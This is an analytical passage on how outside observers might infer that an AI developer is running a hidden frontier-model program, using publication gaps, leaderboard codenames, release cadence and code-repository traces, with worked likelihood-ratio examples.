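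Tighter publication rules, like those DeepMind adopted in 2025, are not a reliable sign of a secret lead. In August 2026, 16 months later, Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind was struggling to keep its technical edge and had missed three release deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro. Engineers blamed the company for not giving priority to AI coding abilities.

OpenAI became secretive earlier. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) dates the change to GPT-3, a 2020 language model, after which OpenAI and much of the industry kept their models' weights closed and their training procedures secret. OpenAI still publishes a lot on other subjects, including safety. Anthropic also puts much of its research on its own website but says little about how it trains its models. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* counts 86 posts on the site from 2021 to 2025.

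Meta and the leading Chinese companies have had less reason to hide their methods, because they let people download many of their models. Meta did this with Llama 2 in 2023, and Alibaba and DeepSeek followed with open-weight models. The Chinese companies also describe their training in some detail, as in the papers on Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. If one of them stopped, that would be more surprising than continued silence from OpenAI.

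State restrictions could cause a similar fall in publication. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information about China's progress. Such advice would reduce Chinese companies' appearances at American conferences but need not affect what they post online. If their researchers stopped appearing on preprints too, an observer would have to ask whether the state or the company was responsible. A fall caused by a state order covering several companies would be weak evidence of a hidden program at any one of them.

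### Which silences are suspicious

Likelihood ratios differ greatly between four patterns: a steady low level of publication, a gradual decline, a sudden stop on one subject, and the disappearance of named researchers. The numbers below are invented, but their order follows from the evidence. Each row starts from a 5% probability that the company has a hidden program.

| Pattern | Hidden programs that show it | Open programs that show it | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
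|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few papers throughout | 40% | 36% | 1.1 | 5.5% |
| Gradual decline | 45% | 36% | 1.25 | 6.2% |
| Sudden stop on one subject | 20% | 4% | 5 | 21% |
| Several specialists vanish from papers but keep their jobs | 15% | 2% | 7.5 | 28% |

A company that has never published much may be small, busy with products or uninterested in academic prestige. A gradual decline in publication is only slightly stronger evidence of a hidden program, because competition pushes companies toward secrecy whatever they are developing. It also doesn't show when such a program might have begun.

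In 1942, Flerov noticed a sudden stop in publication on one subject. Such a stop is more informative than a general decline because a hidden program gives a company a reason to protect the particular methods behind it, while a staff shortage or a general loss of interest in publishing should affect other subjects too. Commercial secrecy remains the main rival explanation. DeepMind's embargo was also selective by subject, and its initial effect could have looked alarming. Suppose a laboratory posts four papers a month on generative AI and then holds every new one for six months. Its output on that subject drops to zero for half a year and then returns to four a month, although its researchers kept working and writing throughout.

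A company that already keeps its training methods secret can start a much more ambitious program without any visible change in its papers. That is why, in the table, only one hidden program in five shows a fall in publication. This signal should work better for companies that still publish their methods, such as DeepSeek, than for OpenAI or Anthropic.

It means little if one researcher stops publishing, because people quit, take parental leave, become managers or move to product teams. DeepMind's trouble keeping top researchers and its 2026 reshuffle would remove many names from its papers even if it had no secret project. Most of these explanations become less likely if several specialists in the same subject stop publishing at the same time and all still work for the company. In that case, the company has probably given them a shared task that it does not want to describe, though the task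 could be an ordinary product.

The last two patterns often occur together, because fewer papers appear on a subject when its specialists stop publishing. Multiplying their ratios as if they were independent would give 37.5 and raise the probability from 5% to 66%, which is far too high. If 12% of hidden programs and 1% of open ones show both patterns, the combined ratio is 12 and the probability is 39%.

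As with the missing fission papers, none of these patterns can show how far the hidden work has got.

### Delay and masking

Papers describe work that ended months earlier, so outsiders notice late when a company stops writing about a subject. Suppose a company's researchers need two months to write up a result, and the company then holds the paper for six months before releasing it. If it decides in January to stop writing about training, older papers will keep appearing until about the end of August. At a normal rate of two papers a month, two empty months would occur by chance about 2% of the time. An observer would therefore have reasonable evidence at the end of October, ten months after the decision. A hidden program that lasted less than a year could be over by then.

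The large studies are even slower. Gnewuch and Ruas's data were about three years old when their paper came out, and the publication figures in the 2026 AI Index stop at 2024. These studies are useful as baselines, but anyone watching for a current program has to collect recent preprints directly.

The models tested in a paper help show how long it was delayed, because researchers cannot test a model before they have access to it. A paper posted today that tests only models from two years ago probably describes old work. This check can be more reliable than the stated dates. Maganur and Kejriwal, for example, date their model tests to September and October 2024, but one of the models was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out in March 2025. The check is weaker for papers by a model's own developer, whose staff may have had the model for months before its release.

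A steady total can also hide a drop in papers on one subject. Suppose a company publishes ten safety papers and 30 training papers a year, then cuts the training papers to ten and adds 20 papers on medicine and weather. The total stays at 40. If it adds nothing instead, the share of safety papers rises from 25% to 50%, and the company looks more devoted to safety even though it still publishes ten safety papers a year.

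*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify publications by title and found that the share about safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic. It suggests that Anthropic may have kept its safety research going while publishing more about its products. The rise at OpenAI could reflect more safety research or less openness about its other work. To tell which, an observer needs the number of publications on each subject as well as the share. The figures also count blog posts for OpenAI and Anthropic but entries in an index of papers for DeepMind.

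A company could easily hide that its researchers had stopped writing papers for publication. Embargoes leave it with a stock of finished papers, and a stock of 30 would let it post two a month for 15 months. The papers would gradually look dated, but an outsider might take most of a year to notice.

AI-written papers have made the total number of publications an even less useful sign of a hidden program. In October 2026 OpenAI released about 700 mathematics papers written by AI (IBTimes UK, *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research*, 2026). That is almost four times the 180 publications that *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* collected for the company's first decade. An unreleased model wrote the 700 papers, so OpenAI's total rose sharply instead of falling while it had a strong model that the public could not use.

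### A test by subject and author

A better test starts with a short list of subjects, chosen before anyone looks at the latest papers. The list should contain methods that a company would want to protect if they had given it a much stronger model, such as ways to generate training data or to train models on very long tasks. For comparison, it should also include subjects that the company has less reason to hide, such as weather forecasting. If the company also publishes less on these subjects, the likely cause is a general change of policy or staff.

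The observer then lists the company's specialists in each subject, for instance everyone with at least three papers on it in the past three years. Any position in the author list should count, because Houssard found mixed teams. Conference talks, staff pages and papers on other subjects can show who still works at the company. The observer removes anyone who has left and should not treat people whose employer is unclear as evidence either way.

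Counting training papers separately can show a halt more clearly than a total count. Suppose a company normally posts 24 papers a year on training methods and 60 on everything else, or about 12 and 30 in six months. If the training papers stop and the rest continue as usual, the six-month total falls from 42 to 30. If papers appear at random times, a total that low would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so the fall is noticeable but not dramatic. If the company also posts 12 extra papers on safety, the total does not fall at all. In both cases, the company posts no training papers when about 12 are expected, which would happen by chance about once in 160,000 six-month periods.

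That last figure is too strong to take literally, because papers do not appear at random times. Researchers rush to meet conference deadlines, and one project can produce several papers. The observer should therefore compare each period with the same months of earlier years, and also check rivals' papers on the same subject. If those disappear too, the whole industry may have become more secretive or moved on to other subjects.

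The same caution applies to authors. The number of independent teams that stop publishing matters more than the number of names. A specialist who writes two papers a year on a subject has about a 14% chance of writing none in a given year. If six such specialists worked independently, the chance that all six would publish nothing that year would be about one in 160,000. If they always write together, the chance is still 14%, because only one series of papers is missing. If they worked in three separate teams, it would be about one in 400.

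An ordinary embargo can also explain a gap in publication. If papers take two months to write and are then held for six, a gap is weak evidence until it has lasted well over eight months. If the missing papers then appear together and describe old experiments, the company was probably just delaying publication. If they never appear, but the specialists are still there and the company keeps advertising jobs in their subject, it probably has not abandoned the work.

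## Leaderboards, anonymous test models and release timing

Research papers can appear most of a year after the work they describe. Leaderboards, which rank AI models by ability, reflect new work much sooner, and developers sometimes let outsiders try a model there under a codename before releasing it. An unfamiliar name near the top is therefore good evidence of an unreleased model, but poor evidence of a hidden program, because it usually means that a product is about to launch.

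### Three ways to rank a model

Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and later LMArena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor enters a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one, and only then sees their names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for contests between pairs. On the usual scale, if two models have scores A and B, the chance that the first wins (ignoring ties) is:

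1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A 100-point lead therefore means winning about 64% of the time. Unreleased models take part in the same votes under codenames.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gives every model the same fixed tests. Its Intelligence Index currently averages nine of them, with office work, coding, science and general knowledge each counting for a quarter, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access, and its charts mark such models "Not publicly available".

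Developers also publish their own scores, usually at launch. These are the only scores that can reveal a model no outsider has used, such as the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level in mathematics in 2025. But the developer chooses the tests and settings, and nobody else can repeat the tests.

### Meta's 27 private variants

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about two million Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. To find unreleased models, they also scraped about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and recorded the models' answers about their identity. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and ten to Google. Another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43.

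A developer often finishes with several versions of one model that differ only in their final training, and lets leaderboard voters help it choose among them. Anyone who counted each of Meta's 43 codenames as a separate frontier model would have greatly overestimated what Meta was holding back.

Singh and colleagues objected mainly that developers could test many variants and publish only the best score. Every score contains some luck, so the highest of many tends to be too high. Their paper gives inconsistent estimates of the effect, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

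Arena replied that these figures came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, which shrank to zero as new votes came in. An 11-point lead means winning about 52% of the time, so the two sides disagree about whether the effect matters.

The researchers also entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Arena correctly pointed out that the margins of error overlap, so the difference could be luck, but a developer exploits such luck when it publishes only its best score. Arena had an interest in the outcome, and so did the researchers, most of whom worked at Cohere, a company with models on the leaderboard.

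They also disagreed about whether the policy was secret. A year earlier, LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, had published rules for testing unreleased models anonymously. But in its reply, Arena promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, which suggests that the earlier wording was unclear on this.

Meta's case also shows that a leaderboard entry can look better than the public product without being a stronger model. The Llama 4 version that reached second place was an experimental one tuned to please voters, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users noticed that the public version lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled answers.

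Under the current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the public ranking includes only models that are generally available worldwide or that the developer publicly promises to release within two weeks. Arena tests other unreleased models under codenames until each has at least 1,000 votes or its developer withdraws it. Arena then sends the results privately to the developer and removes the model.

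Arena still lets developers test several variants and sets no fixed limit. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of variants, for example at three per developer. Arena has done neither, although it marks a newly released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Outsiders can therefore learn that a codenamed model exists and form an impression of its answers, but they don't see its score unless the developer releases the model.

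### Anonymous models and who made them

Developers also test anonymous models on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. A free model called Hunter Alpha appeared there on March 11, 2026. A week later, *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* (Baptista, 2026) reported that many people suspected it came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The phone maker Xiaomi then said it was an early test version of its own MiMo-V2-Pro, according to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*. People who had counted Hunter Alpha as evidence of a hidden DeepSeek model had therefore attributed it to the wrong company.

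Ox Alpha appeared on August 20. 李's *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude，技术特征指向智谱未发布新模型* describes how the independent researcher Ben Davis tried to identify it. AI models break text into pieces called tokens, and different model families often do this differently. Davis sent 25 prompts to Ox Alpha and to GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The token counts matched every time, apart from a constant 75 extra tokens that probably came from hidden instructions. Ox Alpha also used the same number of tokens as another Z.ai model on four test videos.

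Davis was "99% certain" that Z.ai had made Ox Alpha. Another analysis of the tokens pointed to Microsoft, and within days people had become less sure of every theory, according to Constantin's *A free AI model is winning over developers* (2026). On August 26, Z.ai confirmed that Ox Alpha was a preview of GLM-5.3-Flash (ChinaTechNews, *Z.ai Confirms Ox Alpha as Its GLM-5.3-Flash Model*, 2026).

Davis correctly identified the company, but 李's article read the evidence as pointing to Z.ai's next flagship. Companies usually give the name "Flash" to smaller, cheaper models. Ox Alpha's best-known result, solving eight of ten coding tasks, was also consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%. Token counts can reveal a model's family, but not whether it is its maker's strongest model.

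The third case is Kibitz, which appeared on Arena on October 22. Outside testers linked it to the Chinese company Moonshot by its tokens, according to 字母榜's *Kimi K3.1藏不住了* (2026). A day later, Moonshot published a video that showed the name Kimi K3.1 on a screen.

| Codename | First seen | Identification | Under its own name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter Alpha | March 11 | Xiaomi, March 18 | MiMo-V2-Pro, the same week |
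| Ox Alpha | August 20 | Davis, August 21; Z.ai, August 26 | GLM-5.3-Flash, late August |
| Kibitz | October 22 | Outside testers, by October 23 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, in independent test results by October 28 |

In each case, outsiders had about a week's notice. These are famous examples, so other anonymous models may have stayed unidentified for much longer. But the companies had good reason to claim their models quickly. 极客公园's *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), an overview of such launches, argues that Chinese developers use anonymity as marketing, because foreign programmers are more curious about a free anonymous model than about an unfamiliar brand. The publicity does little for a company that never claims the model.

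### Gemini 4 Carbon

On October 28, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Intelligence Index with 59 points, although only selected users could try it, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Arena's rules would have kept the model off its public leaderboard unless Google had promised a general release within two weeks.

Google had announced Carbon and let an outside firm test it, so the model wasn't hidden. Three weeks later Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which scored one point higher and was available to paying subscribers of its coding tool. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had better models on the index. The top model on such an index is only the best of those that developers have let the firm test, so a stronger internal model at any company would not appear.

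The short interval does show that Google had more in preparation. Training and testing usually take months, so Neon almost certainly existed in some form when Carbon came out. Singh and colleagues similarly inferred that Google had probably been testing several versions of an earlier model at once. That model topped Arena on November 14, 2024, OpenAI took first place on November 20, and a new Google version regained it the next day. Google could hardly have built that version in a week.

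### How long must a gap be?

As with filings, a long gap between releases is suspicious only if it is long for that company. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counted major releases up to June 2026 and estimated each company's yearly rate. These rates are a starting point, though the analysis is small, comes from an alert service, and acknowledges that others would define a "major" release differently. If a company's releases came at random times, only 5% of gaps would be longer than about three times its average gap.

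| Developer | Major releases a year | Average gap | Gap exceeded 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 2 months | 6 months |
| OpenAI | 5 | 2.4 months | 7 months |
| Google | 4 | 3 months | 9 months |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 6 months | 18 months |

Half a year without a major release would therefore be surprising at Anthropic but ordinary at DeepSeek. The limits also go out of date as release rates change. SwiftAlerts found that Anthropic's rate had roughly tripled since 2023, so at the earlier rate a gap would have had to last about 18 months to be surprising. The four companies together make about 17 major releases a year, so chance alone should produce almost one suspicious gap a year among them.

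Whether Google had a long gap between releases in 2026 depends on what counts as a release. It released Gemini 3.1 Pro on February 19 and Gemini 4 Argon on September 30. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes Argon as Google's first proprietary model above the cheaper Flash class in more than seven months. At an average of four releases a year, a gap of at least 223 days has about a 9% chance. But SwiftAlerts describes Google as sprinting in the second quarter, in the middle of that gap, presumably because it counted a Flash model. Argon's release date is also debatable, because Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* lists it as released in September although the public could not use it.

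After the gap, Google released four models in seven weeks, the fourth of which was Neon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Anyone who suspected in August that Google had unreleased models was right. But Google had also missed three deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro that summer, so the gap was at least partly due to trouble finishing a model. Argon only matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when it was released.

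### Falling behind

A developer can also keep releasing models but slip down the rankings. Scores show this only when models are compared on the same version of a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro led the Intelligence Index with 57 points in February, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, but by the end of September the same model scored 30. Artificial Analysis had made the index harder in the meantime. In June, for example, it upgraded three tests and removed one (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On the September version, Gemini 3.1 Pro trailed the new Argon and GPT-6 Astra by 23 points, so Google's older public model had fallen far behind.

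A company may also disappear from a leaderboard because the operator removes its models. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had quietly retired 205 of 243 public models, although only 47 were on its official list of retired models. Arena now publishes a list of every model it has retired from voting.

A developer that stops submitting models is harder to interpret. It can't easily keep a public model off the leaderboards, because Artificial Analysis can test the model anyway and Arena does not let developers halt the testing of a public model. If a company stops appearing on both, it has probably released nothing new, so its absence should not count as evidence separate from the release gap. If only its codenamed models stop appearing, it may have moved its testing to selected customers.

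Innocent explanations for a gap, or for a missing score, include:

- **Worn-out tests.** Developers stop reporting a test once the best models all get nearly full marks. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes how Artificial Analysis replaced three tests for this reason. This can explain a missing score but not a missing model.
- **Safety work.** Fixing bad behavior or building safeguards can hold up a release for a long time, but the government's 30 days of testing are too short to explain half a year.
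- **Cost.** Carbon took about 36 minutes and $7.76 per task on the index at standard prices. Neon took about 21 minutes and $6.44. A company with a slow, expensive model may prefer to wait for a cheaper version.
- **Lost access to chips.** This could lengthen gaps for years.

Moonshot is the clearest example of a company that may lose computing power. New US rules restrict its use of advanced chips in data centers abroad. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely, which implies a gap of about six months now. If releases came at random times, the chance of going ten months without one would be about 19% at the present pace and 43% at the slower one. An observer who still assumed the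 present pace after a slowdown could mistake the longer silence for a sign of a secret model, even though Moonshot would be less able to train one.

As a rough example, suppose that 30% of developers with a hidden program show a gap beyond the limit in the table. Chance alone produces such a gap in 5% of developers without a hidden program, and delays and failures raise that to 15%. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so an initial estimate of 5% that a developer has a hidden program rises to about 9.5%. Ignoring delays and failures would triple the ratio to 6 and raise the estimate to 24%, which is far too high.

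### Models that never need voters

Developers put unreleased models on public sites to choose between variants, find faults, collect users' requests and attract attention, all of which help sell a product. A company that wants a model only for its own research gains much less from strangers' votes, and every public test risks exposing the model. The company can instead test the model on its own problems, as Anthropic did with Model 2, or on unsolved mathematics problems, as OpenAI did with the model that wrote its 700 papers.

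Suppose, for illustration, that developers have 100 strong unreleased models and will eventually release 80 of them. If they test 40 of those 80 anonymously in public, but only one of the 20 they never release, then 40 of the 41 codenamed models are future products. The 20 unreleased models matter most to someone looking for a hidden program, and 19 of them do not appear on any leaderboard.

A developer could also hide a much stronger model by publicly testing a steady run of small variants under codenames. Its testing would look normal, and voters would have no way to know that the stronger model existed. This would take little extra effort, because the company needs to test its cheaper products anyway.

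### Changes in a public service

When a chatbot becomes faster, changes its style or gains a new ability, the company may have switched to a new model without announcing it, or may be testing one on a small share of its customers. It may also have rewritten the hidden instructions sent with every request, added a tool or changed how long the model thinks. A change of setting can affect performance enough to look like a change of model. Artificial Analysis found that Neon scored 33.4% on a long-document test at one effort setting and 28.0% at a higher one.

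Style is the weakest of these signs because a company can change it with a few lines of instructions. Speed is not much better. Neon produces about 110 tokens a second and Carbon 57, so a switch between them would be obvious, but new chips or fewer users at night could also make a service faster.

Token counts are more useful, and an observer can track them by sending the same prompts every day and recording how many tokens the service charges for. If every count rises by the same amount, the company has probably lengthened its hidden instructions. If the change differs from prompt to prompt, the company has probably changed how it splits text into tokens, which usually means a different model. Unchanged counts prove little, since Ox Alpha's token counts matched those of an existing model.

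Testing for new abilities requires repeated runs because scores vary by chance. If a service solves 60% of 200 fixed problems, two runs of the same model can easily differ by almost ten percentage points. A daily test that flags the most extreme 5% of results would raise about 18 false alarms a year, so a change should count only if it persists over several days. The problems must also be private, because the company may have trained its model on public ones.

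New model names inside a service are a more direct clue. In August 2026, developers found two unannounced names, claude-marshmallow-eap and claude-melon-eap, in Anthropic's API. 机器之心's *刚刚，Claude两个新模型曝光* (2026) took "eap" to mean an early access program, which would make them candidates for release. But the names are unreliable. In early November, 爱范儿's *一夜之间，GPT-6.2 Astra 和 Fable 5.5 双双曝光，AI 圈疯狂 11 月要来了* (2026) reported that someone had found "Claude Mythos 5.5" in the code of Anthropic's website, but the models Anthropic released that month were numbered 5.2. The company may have renamed the model, prepared a page for a later one or used a placeholder.

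A model used only inside the company could indirectly affect the public service in two ways. Heavy internal use might leave fewer chips for customers and slow the service, though a surge in demand would do the same. The company might also use the hidden model to train its public ones, and a small, cheap model would then improve more than its size and known training methods suggest. Such an improvement deserves attention if it recurs over several releases and rivals cannot match it. A single jump is much weaker evidence, because a better training method could also produce it.

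## Code repositories and open-weight model uploads

Names of unreleased models also turn up in the code that developers publish. Such a name usually means a launch is coming, as it did for both DeepSeek and OpenAI in early 2026. The amount of code a developer publishes is a much weaker sign, because it varies widely for ordinary reasons and developers hardly ever publish the code that trains a frontier model.

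### What developers publish

A code repository stores a project's files and a record of every change to them. Each recorded change is called a commit. On GitHub, where most AI developers keep their public code, programmers usually propose changes through a pull request, which groups one or more commits for others to review.

AI developers' public repositories mostly hold inference code (which runs a finished model), client tools such as OpenAI's coding program Codex, and research code that accompanies papers. Developers usually upload model files, which are much larger, to Hugging Face. They have practical reasons to publish all of these. Few people could use a downloadable model without inference code, so OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open-weight models, lists inference code alongside the weights. A client tool runs on the customer's own computer,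 where a determined user could reverse-engineer it even if the developer kept the source code private.

Training code runs only in the developer's data centers, so customers never need it. Publishing it would show competitors how the company prepares its data, divides the work among thousands of chips and rewards the model. Developers released most of the notable models of 2025 without their training code.

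OpenAI, Anthropic and Google normally make almost no public commits to frontier training code, and that would not change if one of them started a hidden program. DeepSeek is a partial exception because it publishes some of the low-level code that makes its models run efficiently. A new model design can appear in that code before the model is released.

### Names that slip out

In January 2026 developers noticed the name "MODEL1" in FlashMLA, a DeepSeek library that speeds up part of a model's work on Nvidia chips. According to TechNode (2026), the name appeared alongside "V32", the identifier for DeepSeek V3.2, and the code handled the two models' memory and arithmetic differently, which suggested a separate design. Gülen (2026), in *DeepSeek reveals MODEL1 architecture in GitHub update ahead of V4*, counted 28 appearances of the name in the repository's 114 files.

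The press expected DeepSeek V4 in mid-February, around the Lunar New Year, but *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists ten main open-weight releases between January 27 and February 17, none from DeepSeek. V4 came out on April 24, about three months after the trace, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which described the model's test results as competitive but short of the state of the art.

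Technical details suggest that MODEL1 is V4. PaperAgent's *Inside DeepSeek's FlashMLA Update* describes an extra cache and a fixed size of 512 for one part of the new design. The V4 code in vLLM, a widely used program for running models, calls FlashMLA with the same size and an optional extra cache. The match is good, but another unreleased DeepSeek model could have shared these features.

OpenAI's leak was more explicit. On February 27, 2026, one of its engineers opened a pull request in the public Codex repository for an image feature that required "GPT-5.4 or newer", a model OpenAI had not announced. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that the text changed within hours to "gpt-5.3-codex or newer". A second pull request then mentioned a command to turn on a fast mode for GPT-5.4. *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work* (Nolan, 2026) dates the launch to March 5, six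 days after the first pull request.

Noles (2026), in *OpenAI Accidentally Leaks GPT-5.4 (And We Tested It)*, reports that force pushes, which overwrite a change's recorded history, removed both mentions. OpenAI had little reason to erase a meaningless name, so the hurried removal made it less likely that the name was a placeholder or a copying mistake, two possibilities PiunikaWeb had acknowledged. Noles also received an error message containing a long internal name that began with "gpt-5.4". He thought Codex had become much faster but admitted that this could be a placebo effect. The name was good evidence that the model existed but provided almost no information about its capabilities.

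Some clues from those weeks were weaker. PiunikaWeb repeated a user's claim of seeing "alpha-gpt-5.4" in a public list of models, but warned that nobody had confirmed it. The site had also spotted tests that seemed to point to a Thursday launch of ChatGPT 5.3, but no launch came.

Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code, its coding tool, in spring 2026. Even a complete leak of a client tool can expose only names, settings and planned features, because the model runs on the company's servers.

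A company needs to name a model in its public client tool only if customers will use the model, and outside programs need code to support it only if outsiders will run it. If only staff will use the model, the company can keep the name and the support code in a private copy of the tool. The model would then appear in public code only by mistake, for instance if an engineer copied a file from the private version to the public one.

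An observer can therefore learn more by recording a new name and waiting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people find 100 unfamiliar model names in public code. Eighty belong to products that launch within six months, 15 to models that companies abandon or rename, and five to models that companies keep for themselves. When a name first appears, there is a 5% chance that it belongs to a model the company is keeping for itself. After six months, the 80 launched products can be ruled out, and the chance for each of the remaining 20 names is 25%.

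Names in code are also easy to fake. In most public repositories anyone can open a pull request, so a name should count only if an employee wrote it or the project accepted it. Git, the software that records commits, accepts whatever date the author's computer supplies, but GitHub's own record of when a pull request opened is harder to falsify. An observer should also save a copy immediately, since the original may disappear within hours.

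### When a repository goes quiet

A fall in activity is much harder to interpret than a name. For example, a hypothetical repository that averages 40 commits a week might have only 104 over four weeks instead of the expected 160, a drop of 35%.

Programmers commit in bursts before a deadline and hardly at all during a holiday, so commits are not independent events. If they were, the standard deviation of the four-week total would be √160, or 12.6, and the drop of 56 would be 4.4 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. If instead the weekly count has a standard deviation of 14 and the weeks are independent of each other, the four-week total has a standard deviation of 14 × √4 = 28, and the same drop is only 2.0 standard deviations.

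A fall at least that large happens by chance about 2.3% of the time, assuming the totals follow a bell curve. Someone who watches 50 such repositories for a year, in 13 four-week periods, makes 650 comparisons and should expect about 15 false alarms.

Even this estimate is too optimistic, because quiet weeks tend to follow quiet weeks. If any two of the four weekly counts have a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation rises to 39 and the number of false alarms to about 48.

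| Assumption | Standard deviation of the four-week total | Size of the drop in standard deviations | False alarms a year in 50 repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent commits | 12.6 | 4.4 | Fewer than 0.01 |
| Realistic weekly variation, independent weeks | 28 | 2.0 | 15 |
| Realistic weekly variation, related weeks | 39 | 1.5 | 48 |

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses smaller drops in activity. If weeks are independent, an observer who wanted only one false alarm a year would have to ignore any fall of less than about 83 commits, which is more than half the repository's normal activity.

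Such a drop is weak evidence even for someone watching a single repository. If weeks are independent, a repository has about a 26% chance of at least one in a year when nothing is wrong. If a hidden program raised that chance to 35%, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.35, and seeing a drop would raise the estimated probability of a hidden program from 5% to 6.6%.

### What distorts the counts

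AI tools now change how much code each programmer produces, so older baselines can be badly wrong. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Commits per pull request did not change, so commits per developer should have roughly doubled too.

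If output per programmer doubles, half of a team can leave for a hidden project without lowering the count. He et al.'s more cautious estimate, which excludes changes that affected the whole company, is that AI raised output by 46%, so about a third of the team could leave without lowering it. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so the researchers regard their results as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

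Public AI repositories receive more pull requests than they used to because more people are submitting them. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined 2,135 repositories from 224 organizations in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Pull requests rose from 72,290 in the first quarter of 2024 to 285,088 in the second quarter of 2026, while the number of people submitting them rose from 9,571 to 37,897. The average stayed at about 7.5 per person, so halving every count to correct for the use of AI would be a mistake.

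Most of these people appear to be outsiders. In the second quarter of 2026, Bodkin and colleagues could identify only 3,526 active contributors as members, owners or collaborators of a project, although they missed staff who hide their membership. A company could move many of its employees off a public project while volunteers kept the total rising. Counting only known employees would reveal this, but someone would have to check who works where.

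The researchers found visible traces of AI in 17% of the latest pull requests. This is a minimum because some tools, including OpenAI's Codex when used from the command line, leave no mark by default. They also excluded organizations with almost no visible AI use, so the figures may not apply to the developers that reveal least about how they work.

Switching off an automated account can also cause a drop in commits. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that each had at least 300 accepted pull requests in one quarter. These accounts' share of all accepted pull requests grew from 4.7% to 15.2%. That volume suggests automation, though the researchers did not check what the accounts submitted. An account at that threshold contributes about 23 accepted pull requests a week. If they all went to the invented repository above and the owner switched the account off, the repository would lose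 at least 92 commits over four weeks, more than the drop of 56 that looked suspicious.

A change in how a project records commits can have an even larger effect. Many projects "squash" a pull request, combining its commits into one when they accept it. If the average pull request has four commits, a project that adopts this practice goes from 160 commits to 40 for the same amount of work. The number of pull requests is therefore a steadier measure.

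Repositories also stop receiving updates because the work is finished or has moved elsewhere. Inference code for an old model needs few changes once its successor is out. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the number of repositories grew from about 500 to more than 1,000 in two years. AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but the 12% gain in older ones could have been due to chance. An observer watching only the older repositories would have missed most of the growth.

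A repository may also disappear because its owner deletes it or makes it private. Bodkin and colleagues could not access 75 of the 2,135 repositories in their sample, or 3.5%. At that rate, about two repositories on a list of 50 would disappear. Disappearances deserve more attention if several repositories on one method vanish together while the company still employs the people who wrote them, as with specialists who stop publishing papers.

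A company could keep its public repositories looking normal with little effort. AI can write a steady supply of small fixes and documentation changes, so a busy repository doesn't show that the company's best programmers still work on it.

### When a developer stops sharing weights

An upload of model weights discloses much more than a code change, though it still shows only what the developer chose to share. Outsiders can inspect the design, run their own tests and keep a copy that the developer cannot take back. Hugging Face, for example, was able to report that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them at a time.

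On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) described the company as trying to get off the "wrong side of history" while keeping its most valuable intellectual property private. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-5, a stronger, closed model that it must already have had when it uploaded gpt-oss. It also had a gold-medal mathematics model that it had not released.

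OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), says the models were trained with techniques informed by the company's most advanced internal models, "including o3 and other frontier systems". The last three words hinted at stronger unreleased models. OpenAI did have such models, but the same could have been said of it at almost any time.

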